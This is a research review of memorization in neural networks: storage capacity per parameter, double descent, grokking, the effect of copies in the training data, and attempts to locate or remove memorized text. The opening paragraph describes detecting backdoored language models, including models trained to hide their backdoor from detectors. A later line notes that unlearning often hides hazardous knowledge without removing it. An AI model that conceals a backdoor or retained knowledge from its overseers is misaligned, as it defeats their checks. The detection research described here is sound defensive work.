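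A newer method, described by Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, uses losses instead of activations. It makes many small random changes to a network's weights and records the effect on each input's loss. If an input relies on the same mechanisms as a set of trusted inputs, its loss should rise and fall with theirs. On language models with backdoors, the method's AUROC was consistently above 0.98, even on models trained to hide the backdoor from activation-based detectors.

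The researchers tested mainly backdoors, but they mention memorization as another possible target. A stored example seems suitable in principle, because changing the weights that hold it should affect the loss on that example and on few others. But in superposition, those weights also serve other examples and features. Olah warned that superposition could hide special cases and make anomaly detection even harder than it seems. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the signal would remain.

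## Transformers trained on data of known size

Experimenters can measure how much a network has stored in total from its output probabilities, without finding individual examples inside it, as long as they know how much information the training data contain. In *How much do language models memorize?*, John Morris and colleagues did this for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They found that transformers can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, where a parameter is any adjustable number in the network. They also found that double descent begins when the information in the training data exceeds this capacity.

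### Memorization as bits saved

Any model that assigns probabilities to text can be used to compress it. A standard coding method stores a text x in about −log₂ p(x) bits, where p(x) is the probability the model gives to x. A model that has memorized a passage can therefore compress it into very few bits. But a model that has only learned English also compresses the passage fairly well, so a measure of memorization has to separate memorization from general knowledge of the language.

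Morris and colleagues use a reference model to represent the process that produced the data. The unintended memorization of x is the number of bits that the trained model saves beyond what the reference can do:

mem(x) = log₂ max(p_model(x), p_ref(x)) − log₂ p_ref(x)

If the reference model needs 150 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 30, the trained model holds 120 bits of information about that passage. A counting sequence scores close to zero because both models compress it well. Counterfactual memorization makes a similar comparison but requires many retrained models, whereas this score requires only one reference model. However, the score depends on the choice of reference. If the reference has memorized a Bible verse, no other model can count as having memorized it.

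### Random strings

Nobody knows the true process that generates real text, so the reference is only an approximation. To avoid this problem, Morris and colleagues generated strings of 64 tokens, drawing each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so each string carries 704 bits. No model can predict new strings better than by giving every token equal probability, which rules out generalization. If a model compresses its training strings to fewer than 704 bits each on average, the reduction must come from information stored in its weights.

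They trained transformers with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets of strings and added up the bits saved. On small sets, the total matched the information content of the data. On larger sets it levelled off, and they take this plateau as the model's capacity. This capacity was proportional to the number of parameters, at 3.51 bits per parameter in half precision (16 bits per number) and 3.83 in full precision (32 bits). They also ran experiments on text, and trained hundreds of models in all, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters.

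At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a million parameters can store about 5,100 strings. If it trains on 20,000 strings, it can store about a quarter of their 14 million bits, so its average training loss can fall from 11 bits per token to about 8.2 at best.

Doubling the precision raised capacity by only 9 percent, so the transformers evidently don't rely on the fine differences between numbers that the toy model's exact polygons need. The plateau is a lower bound on how much the weights could store, because gradient descent may not find the best solution.

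### A peak with nothing to learn

On random strings, Morris and colleagues found that the peak in test loss begins when the data, measured in bits, exceed the model's capacity. The best possible test loss on these strings is 11 bits per token, which a model reaches by giving every token the same probability. A higher loss means the model makes confident predictions about strings it has never seen. For example, if it puts 90 percent of its probability on one token and spreads the rest evenly, its expected loss on a random token is about 14.3 bits.

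The second descent on random strings is therefore only a return towards uniform guessing. Similarly, the toy autoencoder's test loss rose above that of a model that outputs zeros, then fell to just below it. But random strings, unlike the toy model's data, have no features to find. The test loss still peaks, so a switch from storing examples to representing features can't be a general requirement for double descent.

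They found the same pattern on text, with the peak again beginning roughly where the data exceeded the model's capacity. Unintended memorization rose until the model was full, then declined as the model began to generalize. They suggest that a full model generalizes because it has to share information between examples. This is reasonable for text, but it can't explain the second descent on random strings, which have no information to share. The earlier regression account, in which variance peaks where a model can only just fit its data, covers both cases.

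### Eight billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a language model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens, that averages about 0.002 bits per token, or an eighth of a bit per 64-token passage, which is far too little to reproduce the passage.

The average doesn't rule out verbatim memorization, because a model can store some passages in full and nothing particular about the rest. Suppose storing a 50-token passage takes 150 bits beyond what the model stores about language in general. The whole capacity would then hold about 190 million such passages, or 0.06 percent of the training data, with no room left for anything else. This is compatible with the extraction of long passages from released models.

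Studies of how language models improve with scale generally don't show double descent. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* points to training practices as a reason, and the same arithmetic suggests another. At 3 bits of new information per token, an 8-billion-parameter model would reach its memorization capacity after about 10 billion tokens, which is where the peak should begin. Training on 15 trillion tokens takes it more than a thousand times past that point.

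### Capacity or frequency

Capacity determines the transition in the transformers. In the toy model, by contrast, Jermyn's tests seemed to be evidence against a capacity limit, because the switch to storing features depended on how often each feature had appeared and not on weight decay.

The two experiments tracked different events, which explains part of the conflict. Jermyn recorded when features first took up a large share of the hidden space, while Morris and colleagues recorded when test loss began to peak. In the toy model, exact storage ends at around 1,000 training examples, but features appear only at 5,000 or more.

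Jermyn's frequency test is also weaker evidence against a capacity limit than it seems, because sparser examples contain less information and so more of them fit. This can be checked with a rough calculation. Let q = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active. Ignoring the strengths of the active features, an example contains about nq log₂(e/q) bits. A toy model with two hidden dimensions has 3n parameters, two weights and a bias for each feature. If each parameter held 3.6 bits, as in a transformer, the model would be full when

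T · nq log₂(e/q) = 10.8n, or Tq = 10.8/log₂(e/q)

The left side, Tq, is the average number of times a feature appears, which Jermyn plotted. The formula gives 1.3 appearances at a sparsity of 0.99, 0.95 at 0.999 and 0.73 at 0.9999. A hundredfold change in q moves the limit by less than a factor of two on Jermyn's scale, so a capacity limit would make the curves line up almost as well as a frequency rule would.

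At a sparsity of 0.999, the formula gives a limit of about 950 examples, close to the 1,000 at which the best solutions stop storing examples separately. This may be a coincidence, since the figure of 3.6 comes from a different kind of network and the strengths would add some bits. Even if it isn't, the model running out of capacity is only part of the explanation, because features appear only when there are several times as many examples.

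Changing the number of hidden dimensions would be a better test, because capacity should grow with that number while the number of times a feature appears stays the same. Two results weakly favour capacity. Henighan and colleagues found regions where adding hidden dimensions raised the test loss, as one would expect if the peak moved to larger training sets in larger models. Jermyn's curves also lined up less cleanly in models with more hidden dimensions.

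Capacity can also determine how many things a model learns while frequency helps determine which ones. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Why Larger Models Learn More* for a linear network that learns a mixture of regression tasks. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by the feature's contribution to that task's loss. The best network with N hidden dimensions keeps the N features with the highest utility. This competition is similar to the one in which Jermyn's repeated examples displaced features, although the linear network has no superposition.

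In one experiment, they withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time. Narrow networks learned a little of it at each appearance and lost it in between, as updates for common tasks overwrote it. Wide networks kept what they had learned and built on it. In another experiment, they trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with new tasks, and only the larger models learned the rare and complex ones. In Jermyn's main tests all features were equally common, so no ranking by frequency could appear.

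### Grokking

Grokking is generalization that happens long after a network has fitted its training data. Morris and colleagues originally wrote that grokking begins when a model's capacity is full, which is an unusual use of the word because a network that groks must first have enough capacity for its whole training set. The abstract of the paper's 2026 version, retitled *How much can language models memorize?*, no longer uses the term.

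Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, describe two thresholds that depend on model size. Memorization capacity grows with the model, while the critical dataset size shrinks, so the two curves cross. Above the critical dataset size, a generalizing solution fits the data with smaller weights than a memorizing one does, so weight decay favours the generalizing solution.

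Their framework predicts double descent across model sizes only when the training set is smaller than the size at which the curves cross. Small models then generalize a little but can't memorize every example. Medium-sized models memorize every example without generalizing, while large ones memorize first and generalize later. The researchers tested this on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. With 2,600 training examples, accuracy on new sums fell to zero for networks with hidden sizes between 24 and 40. The dip was shallower with 3,000 examples and absent with 4,000 or 5,000.

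Two thresholds could explain why the toy model has a wide gap between where exact storage ends and where features appear. The framework could also explain why weight decay had no effect in Jermyn's test. If two solutions fit equally well, stronger weight decay doesn't change which of them has the smaller weights. But the framework doesn't account for the clusters of examples that the best toy solutions store in the gap.

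Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that spare capacity is not enough to produce grokking. They trained small two-layer transformers on half of all division problems modulo a prime p. From separate tests on random labels, they estimated a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter. For p = 107, the training answers amount to about 38,400 bits, which should fit into about 49,000 parameters. Yet at 137,000 parameters, with room for nearly three times the data, at least one run in ten still generalized without delay.

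They explain this by comparing two timescales. The memorization time is the number of epochs a model needs to fit random labels with the same information content as the real answers. The generalization time is the number of epochs it needs to reach 99 percent accuracy on unseen problems. The memorization time depended almost entirely on f, the fraction of capacity that the data would fill:

T_mem ≈ 12 exp(11.1f)

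By this fit, memorizing takes about 37 epochs when the data fill a tenth of capacity, 190 at a quarter and 3,100 at a half. A small model therefore learns the rule before it has time to memorize the answers. As model size increases, memorization speeds up more than generalization does and eventually becomes faster.

Across ten primes, the size at which the two times crossed had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which every run began to grok. Grokking began at a size about 32 percent below the crossing, and this gap changed with weight decay. The fitted curves predicted that for primes above about 168, no model size would lead to grokking in every run. There were five exceptions, at primes up to 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199.

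This comparison may be the best way to reconcile the toy results with a capacity limit. Between roughly 5,000 and 500,000 examples, the toy models stored features even though memorizing would have fitted their training data better. This makes sense if training finds features faster than it finds a crowded memorizing solution, which would also explain why Jermyn saw some models learn features and then lose them later in training. How often a feature appears could affect how quickly training finds it, but nobody has measured how long the toy model takes to reach either solution.

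### Why the capacity estimates differ

Song and Ye's 0.785 bits is less than a quarter of Morris and colleagues' figure. Several differences in Song and Ye's setup could have lowered it. They trained with a strong weight decay of 1.0 and with dropout, which randomly switches off a fifth of certain activations, and both make memorizing harder. Each four-token input had only one label to store, worth 6.8 bits, and the models were very small. Their measure also subtracts bits when a model is confidently wrong about a training label. They didn't test these factors separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

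The newest estimate lies in between. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) gave one-layer transformers random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France) and looked for the narrowest network that recalled every fact. They tuned the training settings extensively and allowed up to 40,000 passes through the data. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. For 49,920 facts, 19 dimensions were enough. They conclude that language models may be able to hold substantially more knowledge than earlier studies suggest.

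| | Morris and colleagues | Basareh and colleagues | Song and Ye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information per example | 704 bits | 9 to 14 bits | 6.8 bits |
| Largest model in the estimate | 20 million parameters | About 320,000 | About 21,000 |
| Bits per parameter | 3.51 or 3.83 | 2.04 to 2.19 | 0.785 |

The figures for Basareh and colleagues cover their sets of 1,560 facts or more and count all parameters. Counting them all changes the conclusion because the logarithmic rule describes only the network's width. The embedding table, which holds a learned list of numbers for every token, has a row for each entity, so it grows with the number of facts. At the largest size, it contains 99 percent of the parameters. With the table included, the number of bits per parameter levels off at about 2, no higher than earlier estimates.

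Another of their experiments held the number of facts at 9,216 and varied the number of entities. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the network needed a width of 45. This works out to 2.2 bits per parameter in the first case and 1.8 in the second. Most of the parameters are in the embedding table in the first case and in the other weights in the second, but the number needed per bit changes little.

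The estimates depend on how the networks are trained. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, networks needed far more width for large sets of facts. These poorly tuned networks also gained nothing from regularities in the facts, such as relations that hold in both directions, while well-tuned networks needed less width when the facts had such regularities. Better training favoured memorizing in the toy model, but here it helped the networks find structure, because structure makes it easier to fit all the facts into a small network.

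They also object that Morris and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps, so each string appeared less often in larger training sets. This probably made little difference, because in a million steps with 2,048 strings each, every string in a set of 100,000 would appear about 20,000 times. In earlier work that Basareh and colleagues cite, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures to each fact and 2 bits after 1,000.

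In theory, a parameter can hold any number of bits. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof that roughly √N parameters are enough for a transformer to memorize N labels. Since N random labels contain at least N bits, each parameter must then hold about √N bits, so the precision required grows with N, as it does for the exact polygons. No trained transformer in these experiments came close to this capacity.

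### The same capacity from different kinds of storage

These measurements show how much a network stores, but not whether each example has its own direction, as in the toy model. Very different arrangements could hold the same number of bits. The blog post *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* describes a small network that took a row and a column as input and learned to output the matching entry from a random table of m² zeros and ones. It learned every entry with about m²/2 parameters, or 2 bits per parameter, close to Basareh and colleagues' figure.

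The solution was spread across all the neurons, with none dedicated to a single entry. Each neuron seems to contribute a pattern that covers the whole table, and the patterns add up to the correct entries. The best solution the author could build by hand stored only 1.58 bits per parameter, so it is still unclear exactly how the trained network stores more. The denoising network from earlier, by contrast, can give each training image its own hidden unit.

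Where a network stores its facts also depends on which weights training can change. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), networks with learned embeddings used 128 dimensions to memorize facts involving 16 relations, while networks with embeddings frozen at random values needed 512. The arrangement of learned embeddings can hold part of the information about the facts, so searching only the hidden layers for stored examples could miss some of what the network has memorized.

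## Memorized text in large pretrained language models

A language model with billions of parameters has room for millions of memorized passages. Applied to such a model, the toy account predicts how it would store them:

- Each memorized text has its own direction, which is active on that text and almost nowhere else.
- These directions coexist with directions for general features, as they did when Jermyn repeated a few examples.
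- A text needs more copies in a larger corpus, because the rule R > T/n sets a minimum for the text's share of the data.
- The model stores more texts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap, and removing one text disturbs others.

Researchers can test the prediction about copies by inserting texts into the training data and checking what the model learned. The other predictions are about the inside of the network, where the evidence is much less direct.

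### Copies and corpus size

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained pairs of language models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair was trained only on ordinary web text, while the other's training data also included inserted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions. They first removed web documents that matched these texts, then inserted each text a randomly chosen number of times, from 0 to 256. The inserted copies made up 0.08 percent of the 100-billion-token corpus.

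With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less on nearly all the tests when it trained on 500 billion tokens than when it trained on 100 billion. The toy rule predicts this direction. It also predicts that, if n stays fixed, five times as much data requires five times as many copies. But a larger corpus also mentions more people and places, so n should grow with T, and the required number of copies should grow by less than a factor of five. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a text's share of the corpus matters, but it is only a loose test of the formula.

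The table shows how well a passage's loss predicts whether the passage was in the training data. The passages come from little-read books, and the losses come from the larger model trained on the larger corpus. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

| Copies | One copy per | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 billion tokens | 0.54 |
| 4 | 125 billion tokens | 0.56 |
| 16 | 31 billion tokens | 0.73 |
| 64 | 7.8 billion tokens | 0.996 |
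| 256 | 2.0 billion tokens | 1.00 |

The steep rise between 4 and 64 copies looks a little like the threshold in Jermyn's models. Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, found a more gradual rise in the GPT-Neo models, with verbatim reproduction increasing roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies. Both patterns make sense if each text has its own threshold. With few copies, the GPT-Neo models were more likely to reproduce texts with a simple structure, and with hundreds of copies the structure hardly mattered. In the toy model, all examples are about equally complex, so they share one threshold.

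The 8-billion-parameter models also memorized texts from fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter models needed. The toy rule has no term for model size, probably because all the toy features are equally valuable. When features differ in value, as in the linear networks of Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, a larger model has room for less valuable features, so a text needs fewer copies to match them in value.

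The inserted texts did not reduce the models' general abilities, which fits the prediction that stored texts and general features coexist. But this was an easy test because these models, unlike Jermyn's, had spare capacity. Even if every inserted token were new and took 3 bits to store, the total would be about 240 million bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that is less than 1 percent of the larger model's capacity and about 7 percent of the smaller one's.

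One result from the inserted test questions does resemble a lookup table. WinoGrande consists of commonsense questions in near-identical pairs with opposite answers. After training on one question of a pair, the models did worse on its twin than on questions with no twin in the training data. In the toy polygon, an input that closely matches a stored example can also retrieve that example.

### When the copies appear

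The order of the data has no effect in the toy model, because every update uses the whole training set. To see whether it matters in a language model, Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters and confined the inserted texts to one half or one quarter of training. The model that saw the texts only in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end of training, while the one that saw them only in the last quarter memorized more than a model that saw them throughout. The texts' share of the corpus can't explain this difference, so the models must have forgotten texts they saw early in training.

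Forgetting could also explain the effect of corpus size. In the larger corpus the copies are five times as far apart, so the model has more time to forget each one before the next. The toy rule explains the same result differently, and comparing corpus sizes can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Models may still store some of the text they seem to have forgotten. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, tracked complex texts that appeared once, early in the training of two models, Pythia-1B and Amber-7B. At a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the model), they prompted each model with 32 tokens of a text and counted the edits needed to turn the model's next 64 tokens into the text's actual next 64. The models never memorized most of the texts. For those they did memorize, the edit count rose and fell between checkpoints with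 no overall trend. A model could reproduce a text that it had failed to reproduce at an earlier checkpoint, without further training on that text.

Duan and colleagues then tried to bring out these latent memories with noise. They chose texts that Pythia-1B got almost entirely wrong at step 10,000 but nearly right at some point in the next 10,000 steps. They added small random changes to all the weights of the step-10,000 model, did this 200 times, and kept the best attempt at each text. The best attempts were about as good as those of the model at step 19,000. This failed on texts the model had seen without memorizing and on texts it had not yet seen. Sampling 200 continuations from the unchanged model also failed.

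These controls are good evidence that the weights already held information about the texts, but weaker evidence that the model learned it from a single exposure. The two texts that Duan and colleagues print are an automated chat-room reply about where to find help in Spanish and a blog's disclaimer, and text of this kind recurs in many slightly different versions. The model's later output in the chat-room example includes a command for joining a channel that is missing from the true continuation, so the model presumably learned it from another version. The researchers repeated the analysis without texts that shared a run of 30 tokens with other training text, but versions that differ every 20 tokens or so would pass that filter.

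The Hubble models would allow a cleaner test. One could add noise to the model whose training data included the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, and use a model trained without them as the control.

### Cutting recitation out of the weights

If memorized texts and general features rely on different directions, an edit to the weights should be able to remove one and keep the other. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tried this on OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data.

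They sorted weight directions by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move along a direction. For a single memorized text, some directions have very high curvature, because a small change along them stops the model from reciting the text. These directions differ from text to text, so each one has low curvature when averaged over a large amount of text. Directions that many inputs use keep a moderate curvature.

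They edited weight matrices in the MLP blocks, the parts of a transformer that contain its neurons. For each matrix W, they collected the inputs a and the gradients g at its output over about 20 million tokens, and computed two tables of averages:

A = E[aaᵀ]

G = E[ggᵀ]

Let vⱼ be the eigenvectors of A, with eigenvalues μⱼ, and let uᵢ be those of G, with eigenvalues λᵢ. W is then a sum of components uᵢvⱼᵀ with coefficients uᵢᵀWvⱼ, and the curvature of each component is approximately λᵢμⱼ. In three of the model's later layers, the researchers kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60 percent of the total curvature and deleted the rest. The method needs examples of memorized text only to choose the layers.

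The edit reduced the share of memorized training passages that the model could complete, producing 48 tokens without an error, from 99.9 to 3.4 percent. On a separate set of historical quotations, where it had to produce the last 8 tokens, the share fell from 99.9 to 16.1 percent. An earlier method that trains on a list of texts to be forgotten did about as well on the training passages, at 6 percent, but the model could still complete 60 percent of the quotations.

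The effect on other abilities varied widely:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recitation | 3–16% |

The model also became worse at predicting ordinary text, by about a quarter of a bit per token.

In the recitation figures, one wrong token counts as a failure, so a model that gets each token right 93 percent of the time completes 48 in a row only about 3 percent of the time. For the 8-token quotations, a score of 16.1 percent corresponds to 80 percent per token, so the quotations were not really retained better than the passages. After the edit, most of the tokens in the model's continuations were wrong, but a model that departs from a text once may never return to it, so the edit could have disrupted recitation without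 erasing much. When the researchers altered the positions of the prompts, the average stretch of correct text rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They don't claim to have removed the memories completely.

The edit seems to separate weights by how often the model uses them. A rarely used direction looks flat whether the model uses it for a memorized passage, an obscure fact or a particular calculation. The edited model's knowledge of common relations, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, but its score on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 percent. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model reasoned correctly up to the last step, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the original model had memorized such sums or computed them with precise, rarely used mechanisms.

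The separation is also a matter of degree, because both kinds of text activate both flat and curved directions. In one layer, memorized text activated the flattest half of the directions 23 percent more strongly than other text did, and other text activated the most curved tenth 26 percent more strongly than memorized text did. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a simpler edit that uses neither curvature nor any data, and just deletes the components with the smallest singular values, reduced recitation by about as much as the curvature-based edit.

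The same approach worked better on an image classifier that had been trained on some randomly labelled images. Before the edit, the network gave the memorized label for 81.6 percent of these images. Afterward, it gave the memorized label for 3.5 percent and the correct label for 66.5 percent, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent. Removing a memorized random label helps because the label conflicts with the general patterns the network has learned, whereas most memorized text doesn't conflict with the patterns a language model has learned.

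### Natural text is harder to isolate

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tested whether the kind of text matters. They trained small language models on simple children's stories. In one version of the training data, 100 stories appeared 128 times each and 20,000 appeared once. In the other, the repeated stories had strings of random tokens attached. They then identified the neurons most responsible for the repeated material and switched those neurons off.

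One of their two methods for finding these neurons removed the random strings well with little damage to the model, but it was much less effective on ordinary stories. With both methods, removing the stories harmed the model more than removing the random strings did. Ghosal and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified linear network, training stores text like the stories by reusing general directions even when separate ones are available.

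The repeated stories made up nearly two-fifths of all the sequences, so the models probably learned much of their general ability from them. In the smaller Hubble corpus, the inserted texts were 0.08 percent of the tokens. Memorized text might be easier to remove when it is this rare.

Still, the contrast fits the toy model, which gives each example its own direction when the examples hardly overlap. Random strings nearly meet this condition, but ordinary prose shares words, grammar and subject matter with the rest of the corpus. The toy account therefore applies best to a kind of text that is uncommon in real training data.

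A network can be trained to keep memorized text in separate neurons. Ghosal and colleagues propose a method in which each sequence switches on its own set of neurons whenever it appears, and other sequences leave most of them off. Later training then can't easily overwrite these neurons, so details of the sequence accumulate there. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing these neurons after training closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and new texts. Loss on new text was as low as with standard training.

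A simpler scheme, which let repeated texts update only one group of neurons and all other texts only another, failed. The model learned less, and its general neurons came to depend on the memorization neurons, so removing the memorization neurons still damaged the model. Giving memorized text its own neurons may therefore not stop the rest of the network from relying on them.

If a model stores texts in overlapping directions, erasing some should damage others. Wei and colleagues tried three methods for making their largest model forget half of the texts it had seen 256 times while keeping the other half. None succeeded, and all three degraded the model's memory of the texts it was meant to keep. This is weak evidence for superposition, because any imprecise method would have the same effect.

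A model that stops producing a text may still contain it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

### Looking for the directions

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues including Henighan, Olah and Jermyn, applied sparse autoencoders, which seem a natural tool for finding stored passages, to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features. The features the paper describes represent concepts. One fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and many respond to the same concept in several languages and in pictures. A detector for one exact text, as Olah imagined it, should not respond to a translation.

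Templeton and colleagues did not set out to find memorized passages, and their method could easily miss them. They found that rarer concepts require larger autoencoders. They counted about 65 percent of their 34 million features as dead because these never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, but a feature that detects one rare passage would almost never fire in a sample of that size either. If the model had memorized anywhere near the 190 million passages that could fit in an 8-billion-parameter model, the remaining 12 million features would be too few for each passage to have its own. Even a feature that fired on a single passage would not prove that the model had memorized it, since sparse autoencoders can produce datapoint features that are not in the model.

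The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still read each one accurately. To test directly whether memorized texts meet this definition, researchers would have to find directions for more texts than the layer has dimensions and show that a decoder can identify each text from them. This would not be enough, because different texts produce different activity even in a network with random weights. Researchers would also have to show that removing a text's direction stops the model from reciting that text without affecting its ability to recite the others.

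There appears to be no published direct test of whether large pretrained language models store training examples in superposition.

The closest research is on facts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched off neurons in language models to see which ones a fact depends on. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so facts don't each have their own neuron. But the neurons involved mostly represent concepts related to the fact. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, one neuron pushes the output towards "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

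A fact stored this way is a combination of reusable parts, which is quite different from a datapoint feature. But a fact usually appears in the training data in many wordings, so it is useful for a model to represent it in a form that suits all of them. Reciting a passage word for word might require a more specific representation.

### Neurons with one main job

Much of the case for superposition in large networks came from neurons that respond to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread this evidence. In InceptionV1, an early image model, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 percent were. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main function, counting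 positive and negative activations separately. He describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

Other results are consistent with this. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested a model that selects some of its neurons for each token. When they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 selected neurons in each layer, the loss rose by just 2.9 percent.

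That figure comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to the same amount. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in the Gemma 3 family. But the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so tracing a single prediction in it means following more neurons.

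If these findings hold up, a neuron's responding to unrelated inputs is no longer good evidence for superposition. The findings also count against the idea that networks scatter each stored text arbitrarily over neurons with unrelated functions. But they don't rule out that networks store examples in superposition.

Superposition can occur outside the neurons. In the toy model, it occurs in the narrow hidden layer. The closest counterpart in a transformer is the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to this stream. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons but only 4,096 numbers in its residual stream, so the neurons' vectors must overlap even if each neuron represents a single feature. Many neurons may write the same feature, though, so this count doesn't establish how many features the stream carries.

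The other reason is that the studies mostly describe what neurons do on ordinary text. A neuron could have one main function and also help to recite a single passage of fifty tokens among trillions. A random sample of its activity would almost never include that passage.

Perhaps a memorized passage is just an unusual combination of neurons, all performing their main functions. That combination would still be a direction in the space of neurons and overlap with the directions of other passages, but no part of it would be specific to the passage. Memorized text would then be much more like facts, as they seem to work, than like Olah's text detector.

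Repeating the pruning experiment of Tigges and colleagues on memorized passages could help decide between these possibilities. If a model can still recite the passages with only its most active neurons, those neurons' main functions are probably enough for recitation. If recitation fails while performance on ordinary text hardly changes, the memory depends on weak activity that studies of neurons' main functions would miss.

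### What the toy model leaves out

The toy model reproduces a whole example in one step, whereas a language model recites a text one token at a time and could predict many of the tokens without having memorized them. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) measured memorization at each token by comparing a model with a second one that had seen less of the text. Across twelve combinations of model and data, the tenth of token positions with the largest advantage accounted for between 30 and 89 percent of the first model's total advantage. In one of these settings, runs of consecutive tokens on which it had any advantage averaged only 1.6 tokens. A model may therefore store a passage as a set of corrections at scattered points, rather than as a single direction that stays active from beginning to end.

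The toy model also has no attention, the mechanism that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. A model must combine many tokens to recognize a passage from its opening, so any text detector has to include attention. Merullo and colleagues edited only MLP weights. Their results show that recitation depends on those weights, but other parts of the network could also hold some of the text.

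Jermyn's repeated examples were exact copies, but as Arnold notes, most of what models memorize from large corpora comes from near-duplicates. Several versions of one text are more like the clusters in the best toy solutions than the separate corners of a polygon. When Wei and colleagues inserted paraphrases of biographies instead of exact copies, the models could still reveal the personal details, and their memory held up across different wordings, so it can't be a detector for one exact sequence.

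Finally, a language model is usually trained on each document only once. To memorize a text in a single pass, the model must retain it through all later updates, which the rule R > T/n does not take into account. Training the toy model on a stream of new examples, with copies of one example inserted at chosen times, could show whether the rule still holds.
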